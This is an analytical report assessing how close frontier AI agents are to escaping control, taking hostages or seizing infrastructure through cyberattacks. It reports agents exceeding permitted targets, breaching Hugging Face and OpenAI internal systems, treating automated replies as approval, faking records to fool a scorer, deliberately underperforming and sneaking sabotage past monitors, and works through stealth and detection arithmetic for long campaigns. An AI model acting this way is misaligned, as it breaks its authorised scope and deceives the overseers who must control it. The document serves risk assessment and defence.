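Engadget calls a November attack on the UK's Department for Work and Pensions an "AI-powered hack", but TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reported in early December that the government had not said who was behind it. People may have directed the attack, so it can't count as one that agents made without being told to.

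### Simulated supply-chain attacks

AISI then tested whether GPT-6 Astra would do the same. According to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, the test ran in a sealed environment without internet access, and AISI gave the model a summary of earlier failed attempts at its task. Astra sometimes responded by attacking simulated software projects outside the scope of the test. It wrote malicious code and created fake developers to make harmless contributions and supportive comments until a simulated reviewer approved the code.

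According to Help Net Security, GPT-5.5 never completed such an attack, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and Astra in 29.2%. These percentages are consistent with 3 and 14 successes in 48 runs each. If those were the counts, Astra's true rate could be anywhere from about 17% to 44%, but its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol would be unlikely to be due to chance.

Another published figure for Astra is 60 of 499 challenges, or about 12%. That is a share of challenges, while the 29.2% is the share of runs that ended in a complete attack, so neither figure can be used to check the other.

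The 29.2% figure also depends on both Astra's ability to attack and its willingness to do so. In the runs without a completed attack, Astra may have tried and failed or never tried, so its success rate when it did try was probably higher. But the reviewers were simulated, and a real reviewer had refused the code in July. Astra may also have recognised the simulation and behaved differently.

Help Net Security reports that Astra often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, but Astra still occasionally carried out a complete attack.

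OpenAI got quite different results from a test it built after the Hugging Face breach, in which GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its permitted targets in 48% of cases and Astra in none. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* criticised the launch announcement for omitting the less flattering independent findings, which were in the system card. Both results can be right, because OpenAI tested for the kind of behaviour seen in the breach and AISI tested for another kind. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that a lack of observed failures does not show that the model is reliable in other settings.

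### How much ability the attacks required

OpenAI describes Hugging Face's systems as "hardened production environments". The systems were real, and the agents had to find flaws in them, but the agents also benefited from credentials that users had left exposed. The agents faced defenders, unlike in Astra's later success on the Zero Energy range, which had no security team. Hugging Face's defenders removed the agents, but only about two days after the agents first extracted internal data. It is unclear from the account how quickly Hugging Face's staff could have responded.

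The attack lasted days, while the takeover scenarios require weeks. But it continued after losing the eleven agents that METR identified as its most important coordinators. They had all stopped by early on 12 July, probably because something external ended their runs. The remaining agents kept collecting credentials and copied source code early the next day. The message board let agents build on the work of others that had stopped, which may partly make up for a single agent's difficulty in following a long plan.

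The agents did not regain access to Hugging Face after 13 July, but inside OpenAI they had a new message board two days after the company rebuilt the service. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found secret keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to become administrators again. But OpenAI had restarted the tests itself, so the agents never had to break back in from outside.

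The agents also depended on OpenAI for nearly all their computing power. They took over a small environment that a customer rented from Modal, a cloud company, and used it to run scripts and relay traffic. The models stayed on OpenAI's machines, where OpenAI could shut them down. The agents were trying to pass a test, which gave them little reason to earn money or copy themselves elsewhere, so the breach is weak evidence about whether they could. For several days, they met the part of the seventh requirement about operating without people, but they did not meet the part about supporting themselves.

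### Near-misses or faulty tests

These incidents could be by-products of badly configured tests. OpenAI calls the breach an "outlier scenario" in which impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents coincided. In its later experiments, models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than 100-fold when they ran with the instructions and software used in OpenAI's products. AISI had chosen to allow internet access, and some of its prompts led agents to believe, wrongly, that they could not solve the challenge within the rules. If this explanation is right, better tests and ordinary safeguards should prevent most such attacks.

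The incidents could also be near-misses. Models from two companies behaved this way in tests run by three organisations, and some of AISI's agents broke the challenge's limits even when they had what they needed to solve it properly. OpenAI found that probing outside the permitted area became more common during one of the research model's training runs, because training sometimes rewarded it. AISI says that in several cases only human vigilance kept the agents from succeeding. Punto Informatico reports that OpenAI suspended the launch of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its protections might not be sufficient for future models.

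The disagreement is mainly about how likely such attacks are outside tests. It matters less for judging ability, because even if a faulty test gives a model a reason to attack, the model still needs the skill to do it. The tests did provide computing power, thousands of parallel copies, days of running time and staff who let early alerts pass. An escaped AI would have to obtain these itself, but an AI trying to take over its developer's data centre would start with most of them.

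The breach therefore comes closest to the data-centre scenario. Agents had administrator access to an internal OpenAI service from 26 June, and staff did not discover this until 5 July. That scenario also requires an AI to hide from the people around it, which these agents hardly tried to do. METR found faked records of the agents' actions in about 7% of transcripts, but all of these fakes were small, obvious experiments. The agents wrote, in reasoning that people could read, that their purpose was to fool the automated scorer.

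## Finding unknown flaws and turning them into working exploits

ExploitGym, the test that the Hugging Face agents were supposed to be taking, gave them the flaw to exploit. To meet the second requirement, an AI must also find unknown flaws itself, in many different products. This ability is recent. In Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, models scored near zero on the hardest tasks of this kind until mid-2025, then about 60% by late autumn.

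### Why a bug is not yet a weapon

Many flaws only crash a program. An intruder usually wants to run commands, and modern software has several layers of protection to prevent that. Memory protections make it hard to exploit corrupted memory, for example by placing code and data at unpredictable addresses. A sandbox confines a program so that someone who takes it over still can't reach the rest of the computer. Browsers have one because they constantly run unchecked code from websites. Privilege separation gives each program and user only the permissions they need.

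A single flaw often gets an intruder past only one of these layers. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes nearly a dozen cases in which Anthropic's model combined two, three or four flaws to gain full control of a computer from an ordinary account. Mythos Preview also found flaws in the same operating system that an attacker could trigger over a network, but the layered protections kept it from exploiting any of them, even after several thousand scans. It did take over a different operating system remotely, through a 17-year-old flaw, but the usual protections happened not to apply there.

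Carlini and colleagues think protections that merely make an attack tedious may lose much of their value, because a model can work through tedious steps quickly. They expect protections that impose a hard barrier to remain important.

### Exploiting flaws that are already known

The easiest tests give the model the location of the flaw. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) uses 41 known flaws in a JavaScript engine, the part of a browser that runs code from websites. The model gets a short description of each flaw and the patch that fixed it, and the engine's normal protections stay on. Lee and Brumley object to tests that count a crash as success, so they score 16 achievements, from reaching the faulty code to running arbitrary commands. The first researcher to submit a working exploit for one of these flaws could earn a $10,000 bounty.

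In May 2026, the eight publicly available models in the study could routinely trigger crashes, but only GPT-5.5 went on to run commands, and only for one flaw. Mythos Preview, which was not public, ran commands for 18 of the 41 flaws. Four months later, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested. A model gets full marks for a flaw if any of five attempts succeeds, so the score does not mean that Astra succeeds every time.

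OpenAI suspects that memory inflated this score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, so it recalled a different published flaw in the same engine and used that instead. This weakens the result as evidence that Astra can work out an exploit for something new. Recall could still help in a real attack, though, because an attacker can use remembered flaws against unpatched systems.

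To check that Astra wasn't just recalling flaws from its training data, OpenAI built a second version of the test from 20 serious flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after that data ended. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra ran commands much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens. It also found two zero-days and used them in its exploits. Astra's ability therefore does not depend on having read about a flaw, though all of these tests concern one engine, which is only part of a browser.

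ExploitGym covers many more products. Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *ExploitGym*, drew its 898 tasks from 161 ordinary software projects, a browser's JavaScript engine and the core of an operating system. The model gets the source code and an input that triggers the flaw, and has two hours to turn it into an exploit. Wang and colleagues first ran the test with standard protections off, then repeated the solved tasks with them on:

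| Model | Solved, protections off | Still solved, protections on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 |

Standard protections stopped 71% of Mythos Preview's exploits and 83% of GPT-5.5's. With the protections on, even the better model could exploit only 5% of the 898 flaws, which shows that a known flaw can be far from a working exploit. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because each model had one attempt per task and Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks when the researchers gave it six hours. Nobody knows how many of the flaws are exploitable at all.

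The models also found flaws that nobody had pointed out to them. In 69 further tasks with protections off, Mythos Preview exploited a different flaw from the one supplied, and GPT-5.5 did so in 90. Wang and colleagues did not count these as successes. The models may have remembered some of these flaws from old software, but in a few cases the model decided that the supplied flaw was useless and searched the program for a new one.

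### Finding new flaws in current products

OpenAI's security experts tested Astra on widely used software, including a browser and an operating system. They gave it a goal, the source code, ordinary research tools, web access and up to 64 helper agents. The experts supervised for safety and checked the results. They were not allowed to suggest ideas or steer the search, although people normally do both when they use a model to look for flaws.

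After 29 hours, Astra had a chain of exploits that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer when someone opened a file in the browser. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its work to the public version, which took another 12 hours. Astra took less than 12 hours to get from an ordinary account to full control of the operating system. OpenAI's announcement says Astra combined several flaws to do this, while the system card says the finished exploit used one.

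These results show that Astra can find an unknown flaw and turn it into a working exploit without expert guidance. They don't include a success rate. Neither attack would get an intruder into a network on its own, because the browser attack needs somebody to open a file and the operating-system attack needs an account on the machine.

A less publicised OpenAI test, Sandbox Bench, does give a success rate. Its 22 challenges are based on the sort of software OpenAI uses internally to run untrusted code, read files and filter outgoing traffic. All but one of the flaws involved were zero-days. Astra succeeded on 10 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol on one. With so few challenges, Astra's true success rate on software like this could be anywhere from about 24% to 68%. OpenAI says it has further layers of security around these programs.

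Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview, published in April, covers more products but is harder to check. Carlini and colleagues write that the model found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and browser. More than 99% of the flaws it found were still unpatched, so they withheld the details and published cryptographic hashes of some reports, which will let them prove later that they had those reports at the time. Outside contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports, and their severity ratings were within one level of the model's in 98% of cases.

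Mythos Preview found most of the flaws without human help, but Anthropic's staff worked with it to extend some of the browser exploits. Astra's browser attack is better evidence of what AI can do unaided, because the experts involved did not share their ideas. Mythos Preview also found a flaw in software that keeps cloud customers' virtual machines separate, but failed to write a working exploit for it.

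### Real systems with no planted flaws

Companies that test their own models choose which successes to describe. Irregular designed and ran a broader test, described in *FrontierCyber*. The model attacks real phones, databases, software and networks, with a fixed objective such as reading a protected file. Nobody plants a flaw or tells the model where to look. The model succeeds if it retrieves a hidden value that is accessible only once the attack has worked.

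Irregular also places markers to detect partial progress. For example, it installs an app with a unique name on a phone that the model attacks through the browser. A website has no legitimate way to learn which apps a visitor has, so if the name appears in the model's reasoning, the model has probably found a real leak, even if it never reaches the objective.

Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol:

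| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |

Some challenges use old versions with known flaws, so not all of the 86 successes involved zero-days. One zero-day in a common database system let anyone with network access to the server run commands on it. Another was in a browser, but Irregular had switched off the sandbox that would normally have contained the attack. A third let an app on an up-to-date phone change or delete text messages it was only allowed to read.

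The difficulty bands are predictions, because with no planted flaw Irregular can't know in advance how hard a challenge is. It bases them on factors such as how closely experts have already examined the software and how many protections stand in the way. The bands evidently don't quite match how hard the challenges are for models, since Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally badly on the first three bands.

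Seven Elite challenges are also too few to show that Astra can't solve challenges at that level. If its true success rate were 35%, it would still fail all seven about 5% of the time (0.65^7 ≈ 0.049), so the result is compatible with any rate up to about 35%. (The stricter two-sided interval used earlier for AISI's ranges would extend to 41%.) The result does suggest that the Elite challenges are harder than the Hard ones, because a model with Astra's 39% success rate on the Hard challenges would have only a 3% chance of failing seven in a row. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on all seven is almost no evidence of this, because at its 17% success rate on the Hard challenges it would fail seven in a row about a quarter of the time.

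### What "Critical" means

OpenAI rates its models' dangerous abilities under a policy called the Preparedness Framework, in which Critical is the level above High. A model reaches Critical in hacking if it can find zero-days and write working exploits for them, at all levels of severity, in many hardened critical systems without human help. It also reaches Critical if, given only a broad goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish.

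OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said that the company could not rule out this level for Astra. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to reach it. But Irregular, whose results appear in the same system card, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, though it apparently should have if Astra can break hardened systems.

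Both findings can be true of the same model, partly because OpenAI put more effort into its test. It gave Astra 64 helpers, web access and up to 41 hours on a single browser, while Irregular tested the model in a sealed environment without internet access. The wording also differs. "Hardened" can describe any current product with its normal protections on, as OpenAI's browser was by the end. "Fully hardened" suggests a target with every available protection, and Irregular's browser result clearly fell short of that because the sandbox was off.

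The harder part of OpenAI's definition to meet is "many". One browser and one operating system are not many, and whether a browser counts as a critical system is debatable. The ten successes on Sandbox Bench and Irregular's findings in databases and phones add variety, but most of those targets were probably less well protected. The published evidence shows that Astra can write zero-day exploits for some hardened products without help, but not what share of them it could break. AISI's later result on the Zero Energy range is more relevant to the condition about whole attacks, since the models there devised new techniques, though they faced no security team.

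OpenAI uses the rating to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. Acting before the evidence is complete makes sense for that purpose, because underrating a dangerous model could do more harm than delaying a safe one. A Critical rating is therefore a good reason for caution, but it doesn't measure how many systems a model could break into.

### From one exploit to hundreds

Money would probably not be the main obstacle to accumulating exploits for many products. Running GPT-5.5 on ExploitGym cost about $35 per task, including failures, or roughly $260 per exploit with protections off. At the same cost per task, its 21 successes with protections on would have cost nearly $1,500 each. Carlini and colleagues spent under $1,000 and half a day on one elaborate exploit for a known flaw. These figures understate the cost of finding unknown flaws, because most searches fail. Their thousand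 runs on one operating system cost almost $20,000 and found several dozen flaws, of which possibly only a few were exploitable.

Irregular estimates that each of Astra's successes would cost about a third as much as GPT-5.6 Sol's if both models had the same price per token. If seizing a country took 300 exploits at $10,000 each, they would cost $3 million in total, which is within the $10 million that RAND allows for a single operation by a capable state.

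Getting hold of the products could be harder. All the successes in OpenAI's browser and operating-system tests began with the source code. That is realistic for open-source software, which anyone can download, but makers of other products keep their source code secret, so the AI would have to work from the finished program. Models have become good at this too. In SRE-Bench, an OpenAI test with 262 such programs, Astra fully worked out 99.2% within four attempts, compared with 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos Preview found flaws in closed-source browsers, phones and operating systems by reconstructing approximate source code. But the AI would still need a copy of the program, and for specialised equipment it might also need the device itself.

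Attacking an unknown live system is harder than studying a copy. The attacker may not know which version is running or how its owners have set it up. Irregular points out that a real flaw can be useless because the faulty code never runs in that installation, or because nothing an outsider sends can reach it. In ExploitGym, an agent can also reset its target after a mistake, which a real attacker cannot do.

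An exploit therefore has to work reliably, perhaps at the first attempt. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that in one case Mythos Preview wrote an exploit that worked almost every time, for a flaw where the publicly known exploits worked only some of the time. It used an approach that one of ExploitBench's creators had considered and dismissed as too complex. However, most published scores count a task as solved after a single success, so they are weak evidence of reliability in general.

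### How long an exploit lasts

A flaw can stay hidden for decades, but an exploit loses much of its value once somebody notices it and the software's maker issues a patch. Irregular compares two models only if it tests them at the same time on the same version of FrontierCyber, because software changes quickly and some of the flaws might be public by the time it tested a later model.

A patch can also help attackers by showing them where the flaw was. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known flaws in one operating system. It picked 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of them. Even after an exploit has been used, it may therefore remain dangerous for years in places that patch slowly, such as many industrial plants.

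This affects how an AI would time its attacks. An AI that attacks a country's power companies one at a time risks losing its exploits after the first few attacks. To attack them all on the same day, it needs a stock of exploits prepared in advance. That stock shrinks as software changes and as defenders use the same models to find and fix flaws, though it may shrink slowly. When Anthropic published its account in April, software makers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws that Mythos Preview had found over the previous weeks.

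Suppose 10% of an AI's exploits have stopped working by the day it uses them. If each target needs one exploit, the AI loses about 10% of its targets. If each target needs three different exploits in a row, the chance that all three still work is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, so the AI loses about 27%. An attacker that wants to threaten a few companies can tolerate those losses, but one that has to disable a whole country at once needs spare exploits for its most important targets.

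### How close models are to the second requirement

Astra has met a weaker version of the requirement, which is to find and exploit an unknown flaw in one well-protected product that the AI can study at leisure. Astra is also good enough for escape and hostage-taking, where such flaws help but are not essential.

To take control of a data centre, an AI needs to find a few flaws in its developer's own systems, and Sandbox Bench suggests that Astra could find some. The AI would then have to get through the outer layers, such as virtual machines. Mythos Preview found a flaw in one of these but failed to exploit it, which is weak evidence that getting through them is hard, since Astra is a stronger model.

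A national seizure needs exploits for a large share of the products a country's operators use, including specialised industrial ones, and those exploits have to work on live systems that the AI could not rehearse on. The tests show that models can find and exploit flaws in a growing variety of products, at a cost a small criminal group could afford. On FrontierCyber, though, Astra failed 62% of the challenges, and failing to exploit one essential product could protect every operator that relies on it. The second requirement is partly met, because models lack breadth and reliability more than the basic skill.

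## Keeping up a campaign for weeks without being caught

The third requirement is to pursue a plan for weeks, and the fourth is to stay undetected and survive eviction. Exploits are of little use to an AI that loses track of its plan or that defenders remove from the network before it finishes. These two requirements are hard to separate because a mistake that wastes the AI's time may also alert a security team.

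### How long human intruders last

Mandiant, a Google business that investigates break-ins, publishes yearly figures on dwell time, the number of days an intruder is in a network before being detected. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports a global median of 14 days for 2025, up from 11 the year before. That median combines very different intruders. Criminals who want a ransom usually work fast and then announce themselves. Spies try to keep their access, and the median for espionage cases was 122 days. Some intruders who used BRICKSTORM, a hidden access tool, stayed for nearly 400 days. US agencies reported in 2024 that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group, had kept access to some infrastructure networks for at least five years.

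Staying that long depends in large part on where the intruder hides. Mandiant (2026) says the intruders who last longest often settle in devices at the edge of a network, such as routers, which usually lack monitoring. From there they can collect passwords without touching the computers that the security team watches. BRICKSTORM also survives restarts and standard clean-ups. Many companies keep logs for only 90 days, so by the time they find an intruder, they may have no record of how it got in, and the way in may still be open.

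These figures cover only intrusions that somebody found and Mandiant investigated. The median probably understates how long the best spies stay, because some of them are still undetected.

During a stay of 122 days, the malware may sit idle for much of the time. An AI could do the same, so it would not have to reason without a break for months. It would need to keep accurate notes for when it resumed, and avoid doing anything rash.

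### Whether agents can keep a plan together

CyScenarioBench is closer to a real campaign than single hacking tasks are, because it tests whether a model can carry out a whole attack, including changing the plan and recovering when a step fails. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 59% of attempts on average, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra solved nine of the ten long scenarios at least once, including one that no OpenAI model had solved before. If the average covers those ten, Astra succeeded about two thirds of the time on the nine it could solve. Its main weakness on this test is therefore unreliability, which matters less to an attacker who can try again. Irregular's assessment gives no durations for the scenarios, so the scores do not show how Astra would do over several weeks.

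The software that researchers build for long runs suggests that agents can forget earlier work and get stuck repeating themselves. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* used software that replaced the older part of a run's record with the model's own summary once the record passed 130,000 tokens. An agent may forget anything the summary leaves out, unless it has saved it elsewhere. On the tests outside hacking, a second model ended a run when the agent had submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row. The study cites 2025 research in which longer runs made performance worse. Newer models use long runs much better, but these problems explain why a large token budget does not guarantee steady progress.

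AI agents can also report successes they have not had. Claude, for example, claimed to have found passwords for GTG-1002, but they did not work. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes how hundreds of exploits that did not work appeared online after the makers of PHP, a programming language for websites, patched two flaws in October. Security researchers had to check each one. Many defenders blame language models for such exploits. An agent that wrote one and wrongly concluded that it worked could base the rest of its plan on it.

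A model can often correct this kind of mistake quickly when hacking, because a password either works or doesn't. But it gets no such feedback on whether anyone has noticed the intrusion. The AISI researchers point out that how well a model uses a large budget depends strongly on the feedback it receives, so a model may be much better at gaining access than at judging when to lie low.

A campaign can also outlast any single agent. Agents that attacked Hugging Face kept going by leaving notes for one another, and criminals now build such memory into their tools. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) describes a server Google found that held instructions, knowledge files and memory folders for AI agents and was managing more than 23,800 stolen passwords and keys. Such records let an attacker break a long campaign into short tasks that agents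 can already do.

Coordinating those tasks is a separate skill. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for hacking-related violations between March 2025 and March 2026 and concluded that orchestration, more than technical skill, now separates high-risk users from low-risk ones. The finding is about people who direct AI, but an AI working alone would have to coordinate the tasks itself.

The most relevant real case is a 2026 intrusion into Taiwanese government systems. Dream, the Israeli security firm that discovered it, says the attack ran largely on its own for four days. *The Taiwan attack was built with two free downloads*, an SC Media commentary, reports that the attack used up to eight helper agents at once, changed its approach when one failed and compromised 85 employee accounts. Dream sells cyber defence and "largely" leaves room for human help, so the case is only moderate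 evidence that the attack ran independently. The attack was also much shorter than a campaign of several weeks.

### How reliability compounds

"The Last Ones", AISI's 32-step range, is a convenient unit for estimating how reliability holds up over a longer campaign. Ten such attacks in a row represent about five weeks of an expert's work. The two versions of Mythos Preview finished 30% and 60% of their attempts. If all 32 steps are equally hard and independent, the success rate per step is the 32nd root of the overall rate:

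- 0.30^(1/32) ≈ 96.3%
- 0.60^(1/32) ≈ 98.4%

The chance of finishing ten attacks in a row (320 steps) is then about 0.0006% (0.30^10) for the first version and about 0.6% (0.60^10) for the second.

These odds improve enormously if the agent can try a failed step again. The second version fails a step about 1.6% of the time, so two independent tries would both fail only about 0.025% of the time. Its chance of finishing all 320 steps rises to about 92%. However, a second try may fail for the same reason as the first. The result depends on how many failures it fixes:

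| Effect of one retry per failed step | Chance of finishing 320 steps, 30% version | Chance of finishing 320 steps, 60% version |
|---|---|---|
| No retry | 0.0006% | 0.6% |
| Fixes half of failures | 0.3% | 8% |
| Fixes nine in ten failures | 31% | 60% |
| Independent of the first try | 65% | 92% |

The last row is probably too optimistic. Agents on the range could already repeat a failed step until they ran out of tokens, so repetition had not fixed the remaining failures. The steps also aren't equally hard. The first version's failed runs stopped after about 18 steps on average, which suggests that a few obstacles may cause most of the failures. A real attacker might get around such an obstacle by choosing another route or victim, if the plan allows it.

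GPT-6.2 Astra is more reliable, but a short run of successes is weak evidence that it could sustain a long campaign. Its perfect score on the Zero Energy range is compatible with a true success rate of 74%. At that rate, it would complete ten similar attacks in a row only about 5% of the time, compared with about 90% of the time at a 99% success rate.

### The daily risk of detection

The longer a campaign runs, the more likely defenders are to catch the agent, even if it makes no mistakes. If they have a 5% chance of catching it each day, its chance of lasting 30 days is 0.95^30, or about 21%. A 5% daily risk is a reasonable starting point because it implies a median stay of 13.5 days, close to Mandiant's overall figure. The 122-day median for espionage implies a daily risk of only about 0.6%, which would give an intruder about an 84% chance of lasting 30 days.

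Multiplying these figures by the 92% chance of finishing all 320 steps gives a 30-day campaign about a 20% chance of success at the higher daily risk and 78% at the lower one. Better stealth would therefore help an agent that recovers well from mistakes much more than better reliability would.

The multiplication is valid only if mistakes don't make detection more likely, and they probably do. At a failure rate of 1.6% per step, the agent would fail about five times in 320 steps. If each failure had a 10% chance of exposing it, defenders would catch it about 40% of the time from its failures alone. Retries are therefore much less useful on a closely watched network than on a range without defenders.

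The daily risk of being caught probably also changes over time. An intruder may be most exposed while it is breaking in and exploring, then harder to find once it has settled in, which would make the second week safer than the first. The risk rises again if the intruder starts moving through the network or touching important equipment, as it would have to do before a takeover.

Detection matters most when the AI needs to keep all of its footholds. Suppose it has one in each of ten networks, and each has a 21% chance of lasting 30 days. At least one would survive about 91% of the time, but all ten would survive only about once in five million tries. These figures assume that detection in one network doesn't affect the others, but a company that finds the malware may publish its traces, and the other nine can then search for them.

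### Evidence on stealth

Irregular's results suggest that stealth is improving more slowly than other hacking skills. From GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra, the average score on CyScenarioBench more than doubled, while the score on Evasion tasks stayed just above 50%. Astra failed every attempt at two of the 22 challenges in Irregular's single-task suite, and both must have been Evasion tasks, because it had perfect scores in the other two categories. But with 22 challenges divided among three categories, few test Evasion, so the suite could easily miss a modest improvement.

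Hiding from an AI's own developer is a different skill, and the trend in that skill is more worrying. OpenAI found that Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to reveal incriminating information there. In tests that pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it deliberately underperformed without being detected and sometimes got sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was concealing messages inside ordinary text. These results do not show that Astra could keep up a deception for weeks.

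In real attacks, agentic offensive frameworks such as ARTEX are fast and easy to notice. Google's analysts say the frameworks "trade stealth for velocity" and leave recognisable traces in network traffic and code. The Irish cyber security agency expects them to trigger decoys, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends*. Its British counterpart recommends tripwires, which Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* says give early warning and use up the agent's time and attempts. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) advises watching for unusual bursts of activity, as MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* reports.

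However, criminals' noisy attacks are weak evidence that the best models cannot attack quietly. Someone who wants to steal data in an afternoon has little reason to hide. Many attackers also use cheap models. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* reports the FBI's finding that DeepSeek's inexpensive Flash models dominate the use of ARTEX. Google expects stealth to improve, and in its report of 16 November it predicted sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks within three to six months, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*.

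### When speed can replace stealth

An attack that finishes before anyone can respond may not need to be stealthy. The FBI says some ARTEX intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours. In another case, an attacker used AI agents to plan, build and run a campaign that stole thousands of passwords and keys in less than six hours. John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, said in ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* that criminals would gravitate to attacks "faster than we can respond to".

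Simple arithmetic supports him. A quiet intruder with a 5% daily risk of detection has a 79% chance of being caught within 30 days. An intruder who is 20 times as likely to be noticed in any given hour but finishes in three hours has only a 12% chance. Even if someone notices, they may act too late. Florian Roth, head of research at the security firm Nextron Systems, points out that an alert can arrive in seconds while the decision to shut down an important system can take an hour.

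Defenders can automate their responses too, but attackers have an advantage because they don't mind breaking things. Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warns in ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* that automated defence may struggle to keep up for this reason. An organisation has to be confident that its automated defences won't shut down something essential by mistake. It could start by automating low-risk actions, which would shorten some delays without giving an AI control of every system.

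Speed is enough when the attacker wants to do something defenders cannot undo, such as stealing data. It is much less useful for keeping lasting control, because defenders can still disconnect machines and rebuild them after the attack. Ransomware groups now also try to destroy backups, which slows recovery, but keeping a company offline is different from controlling its equipment.

An AI that can copy itself out quickly could escape through a fast attack instead of a stealthy one, but a very large model on a restricted connection might need weeks. After escaping, it has to keep its computing power. In one case Google described, attackers with stolen credentials made millions of requests to AI models in about a day before someone revoked the credentials. An escaped AI that behaved like this would keep losing its stolen access, although it could survive if it had enough copies elsewhere.

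Speed helps an AI least in controlling a data centre, because staff can cut the power once they notice, even if the AI seized the servers in ten minutes. The results on evading OpenAI's monitors are therefore more relevant here than ARTEX's speed.

Hostage-taking can still work if defenders discover the AI after it makes its threat, and acting quickly may help the AI cause damage before they respond. Preparing a credible threat takes longer, because the AI has to find suitable targets and learn how their equipment works. It then has to keep enough access to carry out the threat while the victims search for the AI.

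An AI trying to seize a country's infrastructure might end with a very fast attack on many companies at once. It would first have to build up access to them, and detection at a few could warn the rest. A quick attack could cause a blackout without months of hiding at every company. But if the AI wanted to control the infrastructure instead of just disabling it, it would also have to stop defenders from forcing it out afterwards.

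## Attacking industrial control systems

The fifth requirement is that an AI can produce a chosen physical effect through operational technology. Without this ability, even a fast attack on many power companies would not cause a blackout. AI models have now produced such effects in a laboratory, but the known AI-assisted attacks on real industrial systems fell well short of doing so.

### From access to a physical effect

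The controllers in most plants are small, sturdy computers called programmable logic controllers (PLCs). Some accept commands from anyone who can connect to them, so an intruder can often change something, but getting a particular result is harder. The same model of controller may run a chlorine pump at one plant and a conveyor belt at another, so the intruder has to learn what each signal controls at this plant and predict how the process will react.

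Even a well-chosen command may not have the intended result. A separate safety system may shut the process down, some machines have mechanical limits that software cannot override, and staff can often work valves and breakers by hand. In 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, but crews restored it within hours by operating equipment manually. A safety shutdown or a few hours without power may be enough for an attacker who only wants an outage, but not for one who wants to run the plant or destroy a particular machine.

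Two attacks on Israeli targets show how much the attacker's knowledge matters. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) describes both, drawing on a survey of about 40 incidents in the second quarter of 2026 by the security company Kaspersky. At a food producer, an intruder changed the settings of a refrigeration system so that it wrecked its own compressors, and engineers needed most of a week to rebuild it. ZionSiphon, malware aimed at water plants, deleted itself because of a coding error. Even without the error, it could not have done much, because its developers had finished the part that spreads between computers but not the part that operates the plant.

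Help Net Security slightly oversimplifies by attributing the whole difference to knowledge of the machinery. A programming mistake stopped ZionSiphon first, and language models are good at catching such mistakes. But fixing it would have produced malware that reached a water plant and then did almost nothing.

### "Cooling Tower"

AISI's "Cooling Tower" range simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. As in "The Last Ones", the model starts with access to a small network that has no defenders.

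The first version of Mythos Preview failed to finish the range in April 2026. It got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, so AISI cautioned that the failure did not necessarily show that the model was bad at attacking OT. A model can score low on an industrial test because it is not good enough at ordinary hacking to reach the industrial part.

In May, a later checkpoint of Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the "Cooling Tower" range, succeeding in three of ten attempts. If all seven steps were equally hard, its success rate per step would be about 84% (0.30^(1/7)), compared with 98% for the same checkpoint on "The Last Ones". This doesn't show that industrial steps are harder, because a step on "Cooling Tower" may involve more work, and with ten attempts on each range the difference could be luck.

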